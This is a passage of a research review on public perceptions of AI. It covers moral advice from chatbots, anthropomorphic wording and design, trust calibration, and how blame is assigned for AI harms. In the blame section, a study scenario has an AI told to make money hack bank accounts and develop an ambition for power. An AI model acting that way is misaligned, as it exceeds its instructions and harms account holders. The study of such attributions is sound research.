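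Participants generally preferred the machine's answers. Asked which author was more intelligent, the median participant chose GPT-4 in three more of the ten pairs than they chose the student. Participants also chose GPT-4 more often as the more virtuous, trustworthy and fair author and as the better person, but by smaller margins. GPT-4 had no clear advantage in compassion.

Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with the best of 68 students' answers, but the students were taking an introductory course, so the competition was only moderately strong. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

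Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, 900 online evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that such results should be treated with caution. One concern is that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

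Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, raised that worry and avoided it by using 20 columns published after the release of their model, GPT-4. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so it could imitate his style. The judges, who didn't know who had written what, included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and lay people. They rated GPT-4's advice about as useful as that of Appiah, a professional ethicist. When they had to choose, they took GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Lay people chose it more often than the experts did, and the experts' slight preference for it could easily be due to chance.

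People can prefer an AI's moral answers without believing that the AI has a mind. In an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, participants preferred the computer's answers and were told at the end that a computer had written half of the answers. When later asked for their views on AI, they averaged 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice, and 2.3 for the likelihood that a computer could ever become conscious.

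The contradiction here is smaller than it seems. The people who picked GPT-4 as the "better person" thought they were judging human beings, so they were not crediting a machine with virtue. Also, unlike a promise or an apology, advice has a value that does not depend much on what the adviser feels, because a reader can check whether the reasons are good. If a bank's chatbot explains why a customer should tell her brother about a joint debt, she can find the explanation wise and use it without supposing that the chatbot cares about her brother.

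People do object to advice because it comes from an AI. In a further experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 people considered the same columns. Of those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% preferred to hear from a human expert. Among people who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% favoured the human's when the authors were named and 46.3% when they were not. Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice from an AI greatly reduces people's resistance to it. But the first group said whom they would want advice from, while the others said which advice was more useful, and a person can without contradiction want a human adviser and admit that the machine's answer was better. The two groups who read the advice answered the same question, so comparing them is more reliable. Naming the authors raised the preference for the human's advice by about 7 percentage points.

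Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar bias: participants were less likely to agree with a moral judgement if they believed an AI had produced it, whether or not one had. But the disagreement could have caused the belief, since people may guess that a judgement they dislike came from a machine.

### Do people expect a smarter machine to be a better one?

People draw moral conclusions from intelligence too. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine experiments with about 3,900 people in Britain. In one, some participants read that experts expect AI to surpass human intelligence, while others read that experts expect AI never to match it. The first group expected AI to be more moral, averaging 3.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.57 for the second. Both groups expected it to be less moral than a human.

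Many AI safety researchers would call even that a mistake, because they hold the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis in 2013, asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. A more intelligent system might well know more about morality without necessarily caring more about it.

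Myers and Everett therefore asked about moral know-how separately from moral motivation. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. Participants then read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, who went from very low intelligence to superintelligence after a breakthrough. The know-how questions covered knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action is wrong. (Myers and Everett call this "moral competence", using the term more narrowly than Haas and colleagues do.) The motivation questions covered concern for avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

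Participants expected know-how to rise most, but they also expected motivation to rise, and by more in OmegaAI than in Tom (standardised effects of 1.07 and 0.56). In a later experiment, people who were asked directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait again expected both to rise. But the gap between OmegaAI and Tom disappeared, so it is unclear whether people make this inference more readily about machines.

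Myers and Everett accept that among the AI systems now on sale, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral judgements, which they attribute to developers' work on safety training. Someone who has noticed this pattern would be roughly right about today's products but could be badly wrong about a powerful model released without such training. The experiments also gave participants very little to go on except intelligence. Some may have assumed that a developer able to build OmegaAI would also make it behave well. Myers and Everett raise this possibility themselves but doubt that it fits the results for Tom.

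People trusted a more intelligent AI more, but they did not reliably fear it less. Perceived danger rose in four of the nine experiments and fell in only two, where the evidence was weak. Myers and Everett fear that people who link intelligence with morality will see less need for safety work, but someone who thinks a smarter AI would be both more trustworthy and more dangerous could easily want more safety work.

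### Warmth and hard choices

A chatbot's manner might also affect how moral it seems. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested this with 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Each participant first chatted about stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that either was warm and used emojis or was formal and efficient. The participant then read a moral dilemma, with or without lives at stake, and the chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harm to one person for the sake of others or refused to cause harm.

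Style alone did not make the warm chatbot seem much more capable of moral emotion, or the formal one much more of a moral agent. Its effect depended on the stakes. When no lives were at risk, people tended to see more moral emotion in the warm chatbot and to trust it more. In life-or-death cases, they credited the formal chatbot with more moral agency and emotion, particularly when it recommended the trade-off. These combined effects are less certain because the design had eight combinations of style, stakes and answer, with roughly 56 people for each.

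The chatbot that accepted harm to one person also got slightly higher ratings for moral emotion than the one that refused. Zhang suggests that participants took its answer as concern for saving lives. The higher ratings seem to conflict with earlier work. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, reported that people distrust advisers who reason this way, and participants in the experiments by Garcia and colleagues tended to disagree with cost-benefit arguments. The findings can all be true, since a person may believe an adviser means well and still reject the advice. Differences between the countries or the dilemmas could also explain the apparent conflict.

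### Ratings, behaviour and the age of the data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people's answers to researchers' questions, and people don't always act in line with their answers. Myers and Everett cite older research which found that people apply social rules to computers. For example, a bank customer could rate a chatbot's feelings at 0 and still apologise for being rude to it. Myers and Everett recommend watching what people do, such as in games where they must decide whether to trust an AI. The experiment by Meincke and colleagues came a little closer to this because participants made choices, but they were choosing advice for a stranger and had nothing to lose.

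Ratings also depend on what people see before they answer. The survey by Ladak and colleagues used two-sentence descriptions, and participants did not know several of the systems. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three prompts. Regular users may therefore see more mind in a chatbot than the survey suggests. Banks's *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* included a face-to-face meeting with a humanoid robot and describes the connection between ratings of mind, morality and trust as unstable. A high rating on one of these scales therefore does not reliably indicate high ratings on the others.

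A panel that matches the US population in age, sex and ethnicity still includes only people who take online surveys for money, and they may be more comfortable with technology than other Americans. The British and Chinese experiments asked different questions about different systems, so their results can't show whether people in the two countries see AI differently.

Most of the data are also old for this field. Aharoni and colleagues used GPT-4, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that Meincke and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and 2025 and wonder whether they would get the same results now. The survey by Ladak and colleagues included one early agent, AgentGPT. Participants read that it could break complex goals into subtasks and carry them out autonomously, and they rated its agency about the same as a chicken's. Few of them had probably given such a system a day's work and got it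 back finished, as people could by 2026. That kind of use would probably raise ratings of agency, but it seems less likely to change anyone's mind about whether the system feels pain.

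## Do human-like wording and design change beliefs and trust?

Many critics fear that human-like AI leads people to trust AI systems too much. Testing this requires measuring trust calibration, the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is, because trusting a reliable system is sensible. In the classic article on the subject, *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust.

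### What badly placed trust costs

A bank clerk must work out the right refund for each of 100 complaints. Alone, she gets 70 right. A chatbot gets 80 right, and her accuracy is the same on the complaints it gets wrong as on the rest. For each complaint, she either accepts the chatbot's figure or uses her own.

| What the clerk does | Correct refunds out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Rejects every answer | 70 |
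| Accepts every answer | 80 |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 78 |
| Rejects only the 20 wrong answers | 94 |
| Rejects 20 right answers where her own figure is wrong | 60 |

If she accepts every answer, she gets 20 refunds wrong, 14 of which she would have got right by herself. That is still the best policy if she has no idea when the chatbot is wrong. In the last three rows, her score ranges from 60 to 94 depending on which answers she rejects, even though she always accepts exactly 80 answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, which sounds like perfect calibration.

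So higher trust in an experiment is not by itself evidence of harm. If the clerk has algorithm aversion, meaning she prefers human judgement even where an algorithm does better, trusting the chatbot more could gain her ten refunds.

### Describing a system and designing one

Critics often confuse two ways of making AI seem human. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "anthropomorphization by description" from anthropomorphization by design. A journalist does the first by writing that a bank's chatbot "decided" to refuse a refund, and a developer does the second by making the chatbot apologise and add a sad emoji.

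DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) catalogued the second kind in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They examined 395 real exchanges with chatbots and found 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human. One type suggests that the system can be hurt, as when Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote "Please don't hate me." DeVrio and colleagues did not test how such expressions affect users.

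Human-like descriptions of AI and human-like chatbot writing need separate evidence and different remedies, since an editor can change a headline but only a developer or deployer can change how a chatbot writes. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie argue for more accurate descriptions of AI. Their reasons include cases of chatbot users who developed delusions, and a link between romantic-style conversations with chatbots and depression. But this evidence comes from people who used chatbots, so it tells us little about how people are affected by reading that a chatbot "thinks". The link with depression may also exist because depressed people are more likely to seek such conversations.

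Other critics make testable claims about how AI is described. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, responsibility seems more ambiguous when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed the system. In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, written for the advocacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that human-like language worsens the harms of generative AI and lets big technology companies control the debate about regulation.

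### Reading about AI in human terms

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They made two versions of each article with the same content, but only one used human-like wording. For example, the human-like version has the sentence that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

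The analysis covered 815 people in the United States without a background in computer science. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages in one version or the other. The other 97 read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check whether reading could change views within a single session. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. For example, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies.

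Hou and colleagues calculated the effect of wording as the average change among readers of the human-like versions minus the average change among readers of the plainer ones. They then used Bayes factors to weigh the evidence. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has some effect

A Bayes factor of 6 here means that the data are six times as probable if there is no effect as they are if there is one. Hou and colleagues treat values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect, and values above 10 as strong evidence. This is more informative than a non-significant p-value, which can mean either that there is no effect or that the researchers had too little data to find one.

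When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The table gives seven of the outcomes, and a value below 1/3 in its last column is evidence that readers of the danger articles changed their minds.

| Outcome | Human-like against plainer wording, BF₀₁ | Before and after the danger articles, BF₀₁ |
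|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 | 4.83 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.32 | 2.21 |
| Loss of human control over AI | 7.14 | 1.47 |
| AI matching human teachers | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 7.96 | 0.03 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.21 | 0.000007 |

The danger articles lowered the average rating of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing by 0.32. Both ratings rose slightly in all four of the other groups, so answering the questions twice did not cause the drops. People can evidently change their minds about AI in one sitting, but they seem to respond much more to an article's claims than to its verbs.

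This is good evidence against a sizeable immediate effect, and weaker evidence against a small one. To test for "some effect", Hou and colleagues had to assume how big it might be. They used a distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of an eighth of each scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. Under that assumption, 17 of the 26 comparisons within a single technology favoured no effect. When they halved the assumed size, only five did, and the rest became inconclusive. No comparison favoured an effect under either assumption.

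The responsibility results also need some care, because the danger articles did not clearly move responsibility rankings either. The check therefore shows that the experiment could detect changed views about society and safety testing, but not that it could detect a shift of blame. Every participant also had to rank the AI system, which may have suggested to both groups that a machine can be responsible. The results still count against the prediction from Brookings, because if a few pages about systems that "think" and "decide" readily blurred responsibility, some sign should have appeared among 718 readers.

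Inie and colleagues had already found something similar for trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two online health tools, and wrote a human-like and a plainer pitch for each product. Their 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom, saw one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other in plainer terms. They said which product they would trust more for themselves, which was likely to give better output, or both. Overall, the human-like pitches had no advantage. Some kinds of human-like language seemed to matter for some products, and age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference. The products were imaginary and the choices had no consequences, but the pitches were short, as advertisers' pitches are, and people often form a first impression from little more.

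Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy on whether it matters if a car's AI is described to people as "trustworthy", a word used more often for people, or "reliable". According to Hou and colleagues, the wording did not affect judgements of the products overall, though the effects may depend on exactly what researchers ask.

### Grammar and blame

Wording can affect blame when the agent is a person. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, people read about a Mrs Smith who reached for a napkin and set fire to a tablecloth. They blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled". Other researchers have since replicated the result.

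*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) applies the idea to AI. The study analyzed data from 122 students at the University of South Carolina, who read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the system generated a recommendation and seemed more like the company's tool.

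The averages hardly differed. On a scale from 1 to 100, students gave the AI 49.9 points of responsibility when it was the grammatical agent and 49.1 when it was a tool. The company got 72.1 and 69.3, a small difference in the opposite direction from the researchers' prediction. When a statistical model accounted for experience with AI, students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the agent (p = 0.032), while those with more experience did not. In the same model, the company got less blame when the AI was the agent, mainly from the more experienced students. These results are only weak evidence because they depend heavily on the choice of analysis and the sample was small.

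A difference between the two experiments could explain the weak effect. "The candle toppled" leaves the reader to infer Mrs Smith's part, while both versions of the Dr. A.I. story name the company that made the chatbot and end with the families preparing to sue it. Readers may blame a company less when a report doesn't mention it, whatever verb the writer uses for the AI. Neither Hou and colleagues nor the Dr. A.I. researchers tested that.

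### One reading or years of reading

Defenders of plainer language can reasonably reply that repeated exposure may matter even where one reading does not, a point Hou and colleagues also raise. About 89% of their participants had used a chatbot, and most had probably seen many articles in which AI "learns" and "understands". Reading seven more pages with or without such language would do little to change what they had already absorbed. Small effects could also matter if millions of people read the same headlines.

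The long-term effect is therefore unknown. Tiny effects could build up over many articles or fade before the reader sees the next one. An experiment could test this by giving half of a group of volunteers a browser tool that rewrites human-like phrases in the news for six months, then comparing both halves' views about responsibility and trust. Until someone runs a study like this, critics can fairly say that one-session experiments have not refuted them, but they can't cite those experiments as support.

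### Chatbots that write like people

Experiments on design have produced more mixed results. Mello and colleagues, in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, had 309 people talk to a chatbot that used either a lot of human-like language or very little. People trusted the more human-like chatbot more on every measure, including behavioural ones. They also found it more attuned to their emotions, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole increase in behavioural trust.

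In Mello and colleagues' second experiment, 430 people read six descriptions of good and bad actions by an AI home assistant. Participants blamed the AI more when it was more human-like. Those who gave the AI more responsibility tended to give the company less, with a correlation of −0.68. Mello and colleagues call this strong evidence that people shift responsibility away from a system's creators, and they warn that companies have an incentive to build human-like products because these attract trust and deflect blame.

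The correlation shows only that people who hold the AI responsible tend to hold the company less responsible, which could reflect two outlooks participants already had. To show that human-like design protects the company, people who read about the more human-like assistant would have to hold the company less responsible. The increase in blame for the AI is better evidence because the researchers varied the assistant's character. This result differs from what Hou and colleagues found, perhaps because Mello's participants judged the assistant they had just read about, while Hou's read about language models in general and then judged unrelated mishaps.

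*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found no overall increase in trust from human-like design in a much larger experiment. The research was done at Google Research, whose parent company sells chatbots, but the experiment was well designed. About 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States) chatted in their own language with a version of GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex, varied its response speed, wrote informally, and showed warmth and empathy. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

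People rated the first version as more human-like, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but not as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. They also wrote more to it. They then played a trust game in which they could give the chatbot up to 100 points, with a real reward at stake. The amounts they gave the most and least human-like versions were almost identical. Further tests ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. The Bayes factors in favor of no effect ranged from 11.9 to 34.6, which is strong evidence by the standard Hou and colleagues use.

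The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, the human-like design was associated with more self-reported trust and a greater tendency to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, a version with the human-like name and style but not the extra warmth reduced both. Only about 100 people per country used each version, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

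They also ran an earlier experiment in ten countries, in which about 75% of participants placed the chatbot towards the "conscious" end of a scale. Yet when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it answered (23%). This is a reason to be careful with ratings, since a scale can apparently produce a belief that plays little part in how people think about a chatbot.

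For ordinary conversation, the null result on trust deserves more weight than the increase that Mello and colleagues found, because it comes from a study that had nearly eight times as many people and directly tested for the absence of an effect. It may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot for help with grief or debt, where emotional attunement could matter more. Handing over points is also a different kind of trust from believing a factual answer. Neither experiment compared people's trust with the chatbot's reliability, so neither can show whether anyone trusted it too much.

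### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. About half the participants used the neutral chatbot. The others used the warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis and a cheerful "Amazing question!" All participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

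The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer were also nearly twice as high, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people more likely to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version did not get significantly fewer questions right. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

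In the clerk's case, a warm chatbot of this kind would move her towards accepting every answer. That would help her if she had been rejecting answers at random, but hurt her if she had been good at spotting mistakes. If the chatbot were less accurate than she is, the damage would be serious.

The participants' checking habits were arguably more worrying than the effect of warmth. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary web pages on all six questions, while 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. People who generally trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they accepted right and wrong answers alike. Participants' guesses about which questions were too hard for the chatbot helped them when it was wrong, but led many to reject answers that were right.

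*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports the same problem in a test of chatbots with community health workers in India. Even in scenarios with little ambiguity, the workers accepted more than half of the chatbots' wrong answers. The stakes are higher here than in the plant-diversity experiment, where accepting a wrong answer lost participants a few pence, because a health worker may pass the wrong answer on to a patient.

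### Should people change how they talk about AI?

Bender and Inie, with Peter Zukerman, have proposed a new vocabulary for AI, which they set out in the journal *First Monday* in 2026. News organisations such as the Associated Press also give journalists guidance on the subject, but this proposal goes a long way further. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, offer replacements for many common terms:

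| Usual term | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| Goal | Success condition |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

They admit that some of these are clunky, and say that having to stop and think about what a technology does isn't necessarily bad.

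There is little evidence so far that plainer wording changes what the public believes about AI. Hou and colleagues wrote plainer articles using two techniques that Bender and Inie recommend: they replaced human verbs, and they rewrote sentences to describe people using the AI rather than the AI acting alone. The changes made no clear difference to readers' views. The 2024 experiment on product pitches, which Bender and Inie helped to run, found no overall effect on trust. Neither experiment tested more radical terms such as "unverified software manipulator". That term might well change readers' opinions, but probably because "unverified" warns them about quality.

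The other argument for the proposal is accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether readers change their minds. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, in an abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), argue that words such as "alignment", "agent" and "hallucination" combine a narrow technical meaning with a looser human one. A company can use the looser meaning in its advertising and retreat to the technical one when somebody objects. Regulators have good reason to define such words in rules and contracts, even if the words don't mislead newspaper readers.

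The replacements vary in accuracy. "The students used ChatGPT" is an improvement because it makes clear who did what. "Undesirable output" is worse than the term it replaces because it covers a rude reply and a correct but unwelcome answer as well as an invented court case. "False statement" would be plainer than either. "Conversation simulator" suits a program that only chats, but it poorly describes a system that can also move money between accounts. Someone who learned of such a system by that name might underestimate what it can do.

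Replacing "goal" with "success condition" also has a drawback, since anyone who takes the intentional stance towards a system needs to talk about its goals. A person sets a success condition, unlike the harmful tendencies of the models trained on insecure code, and safety testers need a word for what such models tend to pursue. Bender and Inie are right that "goal" can suggest too much, but in technical work, defining the word would solve that problem with fewer drawbacks than banning it.

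Naming the organisation that used the AI may be the most useful part of the proposal. For oversight, "the bank used a chatbot to refuse the refund" is better than "the chatbot refused the refund" because it identifies the organisation that a regulator can question. The experiment with Mrs Smith suggests that naming the responsible party could also affect blame.

### What helps people judge when to trust

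Helping people notice when a system is likely to be wrong is a more direct way to improve calibration than changing words. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. This is more promising than the result for trust alone, which only exchanged one kind of error for another. It is a correlation, though, and people who know more about chatbots may differ in other ways. An experiment that taught only some participants about chatbots would show whether lessons help.

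Slowing people down can also help calibrate their trust. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, the chatbot presented as coming from the health department improved calibration because its interface made the health workers take more time over each answer. But people use chatbots partly to save time, so a deployer might reserve such delays for advice that could hurt somebody.

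Giving people the means to check answers seems to do less. Yazan and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of ordinary web pages that participants visited. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but mainly when the first chatbot was right, so it helped less with catching wrong answers. They also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues with medical questions, in which web searches reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy, but participants with the AI still did worse overall than those without it.

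Lee and See had earlier recommended accuracy feedback, which shows people how well an automated system has performed in the past. Yazan's participants did not learn whether the chatbot had answered one question correctly before moving to the next, and most chatbot users don't get this feedback either.

Feedback on the chatbot's accuracy is more useful to the clerk when it is broken down by type of complaint. Suppose she gets 70% of refunds right by herself, whether the complaint is about overdrafts or foreign payments. If the bank tells her only that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, her best policy is to accept all its figures and get 80 of 100 refunds right. But the chatbot might be right on 57 of 60 complaints about overdrafts and only 23 of 40 about foreign payments. If she knew this, she should accept its figures on overdrafts and use her own on foreign payments, which would get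 85 right. To give her that breakdown, the bank would have to check a sample of the chatbot's answers for each type of complaint.

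## Whom do people blame when an AI system causes harm?

When an AI system harms someone, whom people blame matters for oversight because a company that attracts little blame has less reason to fix its product. In experiments involving thousands of people, psychologists have found that participants sometimes blame the machine more than the human involved and sometimes less.

### From a crash to a culprit

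Several of these experiments build on the path model of blame. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) begins by separating blame from anger. A person can be angry at the weather, or angry without knowing why, but someone who blames a colleague should be able to give grounds, such as that the colleague meant to do it or could have prevented it. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* traces this demand for evidence to the harm that blaming can do to the critic and the community as well as the wrongdoer.

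Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and injures a cyclist. According to the path model, an observer first notices that something happened that should not have, then asks whether an agent (a person or a group) caused it. If a falling tree pushed the taxi into the lane, the observer may be upset, but she has nobody to blame. If she finds an agent, she asks whether it acted intentionally. If she thinks it did, she considers its reasons and blames it less if they justify the act. If not, she asks whether it should have prevented the injury (obligation) and could have done so (capacity).

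She can answer these questions sensibly about the taxi company. The company did not want the crash, but it had a duty to run safe cars, and it could have kept them away from that junction after an earlier near miss. The questions are harder to answer about the taxi. If she thinks it only followed its software, she will probably ask about the people who wrote or approved the software. If she thinks it chose to put the cyclist at risk to save its passenger a few seconds, she will ask about the taxi's reasons and may never consider the company's duties. Overattribution could protect a company from blame in this way, though the model allows her to blame both.

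*Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's reply to the model, argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other repeatedly. An observer who already dislikes driverless cars might therefore be quicker to decide that the taxi caused the crash.

### Blaming the machine more

In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026), fifty people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, they gave the AI much higher ratings than the user for causing the losses (80.4 against 42.2), deserving blame (78.4 against 45.0) and being able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1).

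Participants mostly based the foreseeability rating on the facts they were given, rather than on a generous view of the AI's mind. The story said that the AI itself chose hacking as the method, and whoever chooses a method can usually foresee what it will do.

People also assigned blame differently when the facts changed. In a second experiment, when the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the user got 87 points of blame and the AI got 47. When the AI chose only the method, it got 74. It got 73 in a version where it developed an ambition for power and hacked the banks to gain influence, which is the closest these stories came to giving it a deliberate value. The AI's freedom to decide how to act raised its blame, but having a goal of its own did not raise it further.

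Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants rated the developer and the AI as causes to about the same degree. Blame for the user fell, while ratings of the AI hardly changed, so people can hold a machine and its maker responsible at the same time. This comparison between experiments is less reliable than those within a single experiment, because the two groups of participants took part separately and differed in average age by almost nine years.

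Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* examines whether seeing a mind in an AI causes people to blame it. The paper opens with a case from 2020, when Stanford's medical centre included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians among the first people to get COVID-19 vaccines. The centre's leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested, some of them chanting "Algorithm sucks".

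Joo first asked 180 people to divide 100% of the responsibility for such incidents among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Participants who perceived one point more mind in the AI, on a seven-point scale, assigned on average 3.8 percentage points more to the AI and 3.0 fewer to the company. In the next experiment, some participants read about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a favourite film, while others read about a nameless program. Tay was blamed more than the program, by about two-thirds of a point out of seven. Participants rated each party separately this time, and the company's blame did not fall. In a third experiment, 101 people again divided up 100%, and they assigned the company a smaller share when the AI had a name and a hobby.

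When people must divide a fixed total of blame, giving more to the AI leaves less for everyone else, so this method builds in some scapegoating. The third experiment also relied on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, and neither result would have been significant on the usual two-tailed test. Joo's work is reasonable evidence that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it, but weak evidence that the company escapes blame. In all three experiments, the company still got more blame than the AI.

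The largest of these experiments found no sign of a company escaping blame. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a collision in which either a self-driving car or a human taxi driver had hit another car and injured its driver. Before they had any details, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more, at 64.0 points against 59.8 for the taxi driver. The difference disappeared once they had received five pieces of evidence: whether the driver or car intended the crash, wanted it, could foresee it, was capable of preventing it, and tried to prevent it.

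Most of this evidence affected blame as the path model predicts, for both cars and humans. Intention raised blame by about 12 points for the human and 6 for the car, and an effort to prevent the crash lowered it. Contrary to the model, people put more blame on drivers and cars with low capability. Stojilović and colleagues suspect this happened because their wording described general driving skill, whereas the model concerns the capacity to avoid a particular crash.

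Participants gave the car only 23 points out of 100 for being human-like, so they did not need to see it as a person to blame it. They gave the self-driving car's company 68 points for blame, compared with 35 for the taxi driver's company. The car's programmer got 71 and its manufacturer 66, while the taxi driver's old driving instructor got 21. Blaming the machine seems to have led people to blame the businesses behind it and, less fairly, the injured driver, who got 26 points after a crash with a self-driving car and 21 after a crash with a taxi driver.

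### Blaming the machine less

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to assign blame for crashes in which a car driven jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved, people put nearly all the blame on the second driver, with no reliable difference between human and machine.

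In other crashes, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. People in these crashes' scenarios rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a combined measure of blame and causation. They gave the machine 76 points when a machine did all the driving, but 60 when a human was supposed to be supervising it, although the machine had made the same mistake.

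Awad and colleagues compare this with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. The researchers fear that the public will put too little pressure on carmakers after such crashes. They point out that before the 1960s, people blamed crash injuries on bad driving, and manufacturers designed cars to protect their occupants only after regulation forced them to.

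This concern may be overstated. When Awad and colleagues repeated the experiment with realistic newspaper articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap in blame between human and machine shrank to 2.6 points. The gap was still statistically significant, but it is unlikely to be large enough to decide whether the public demands safer cars.

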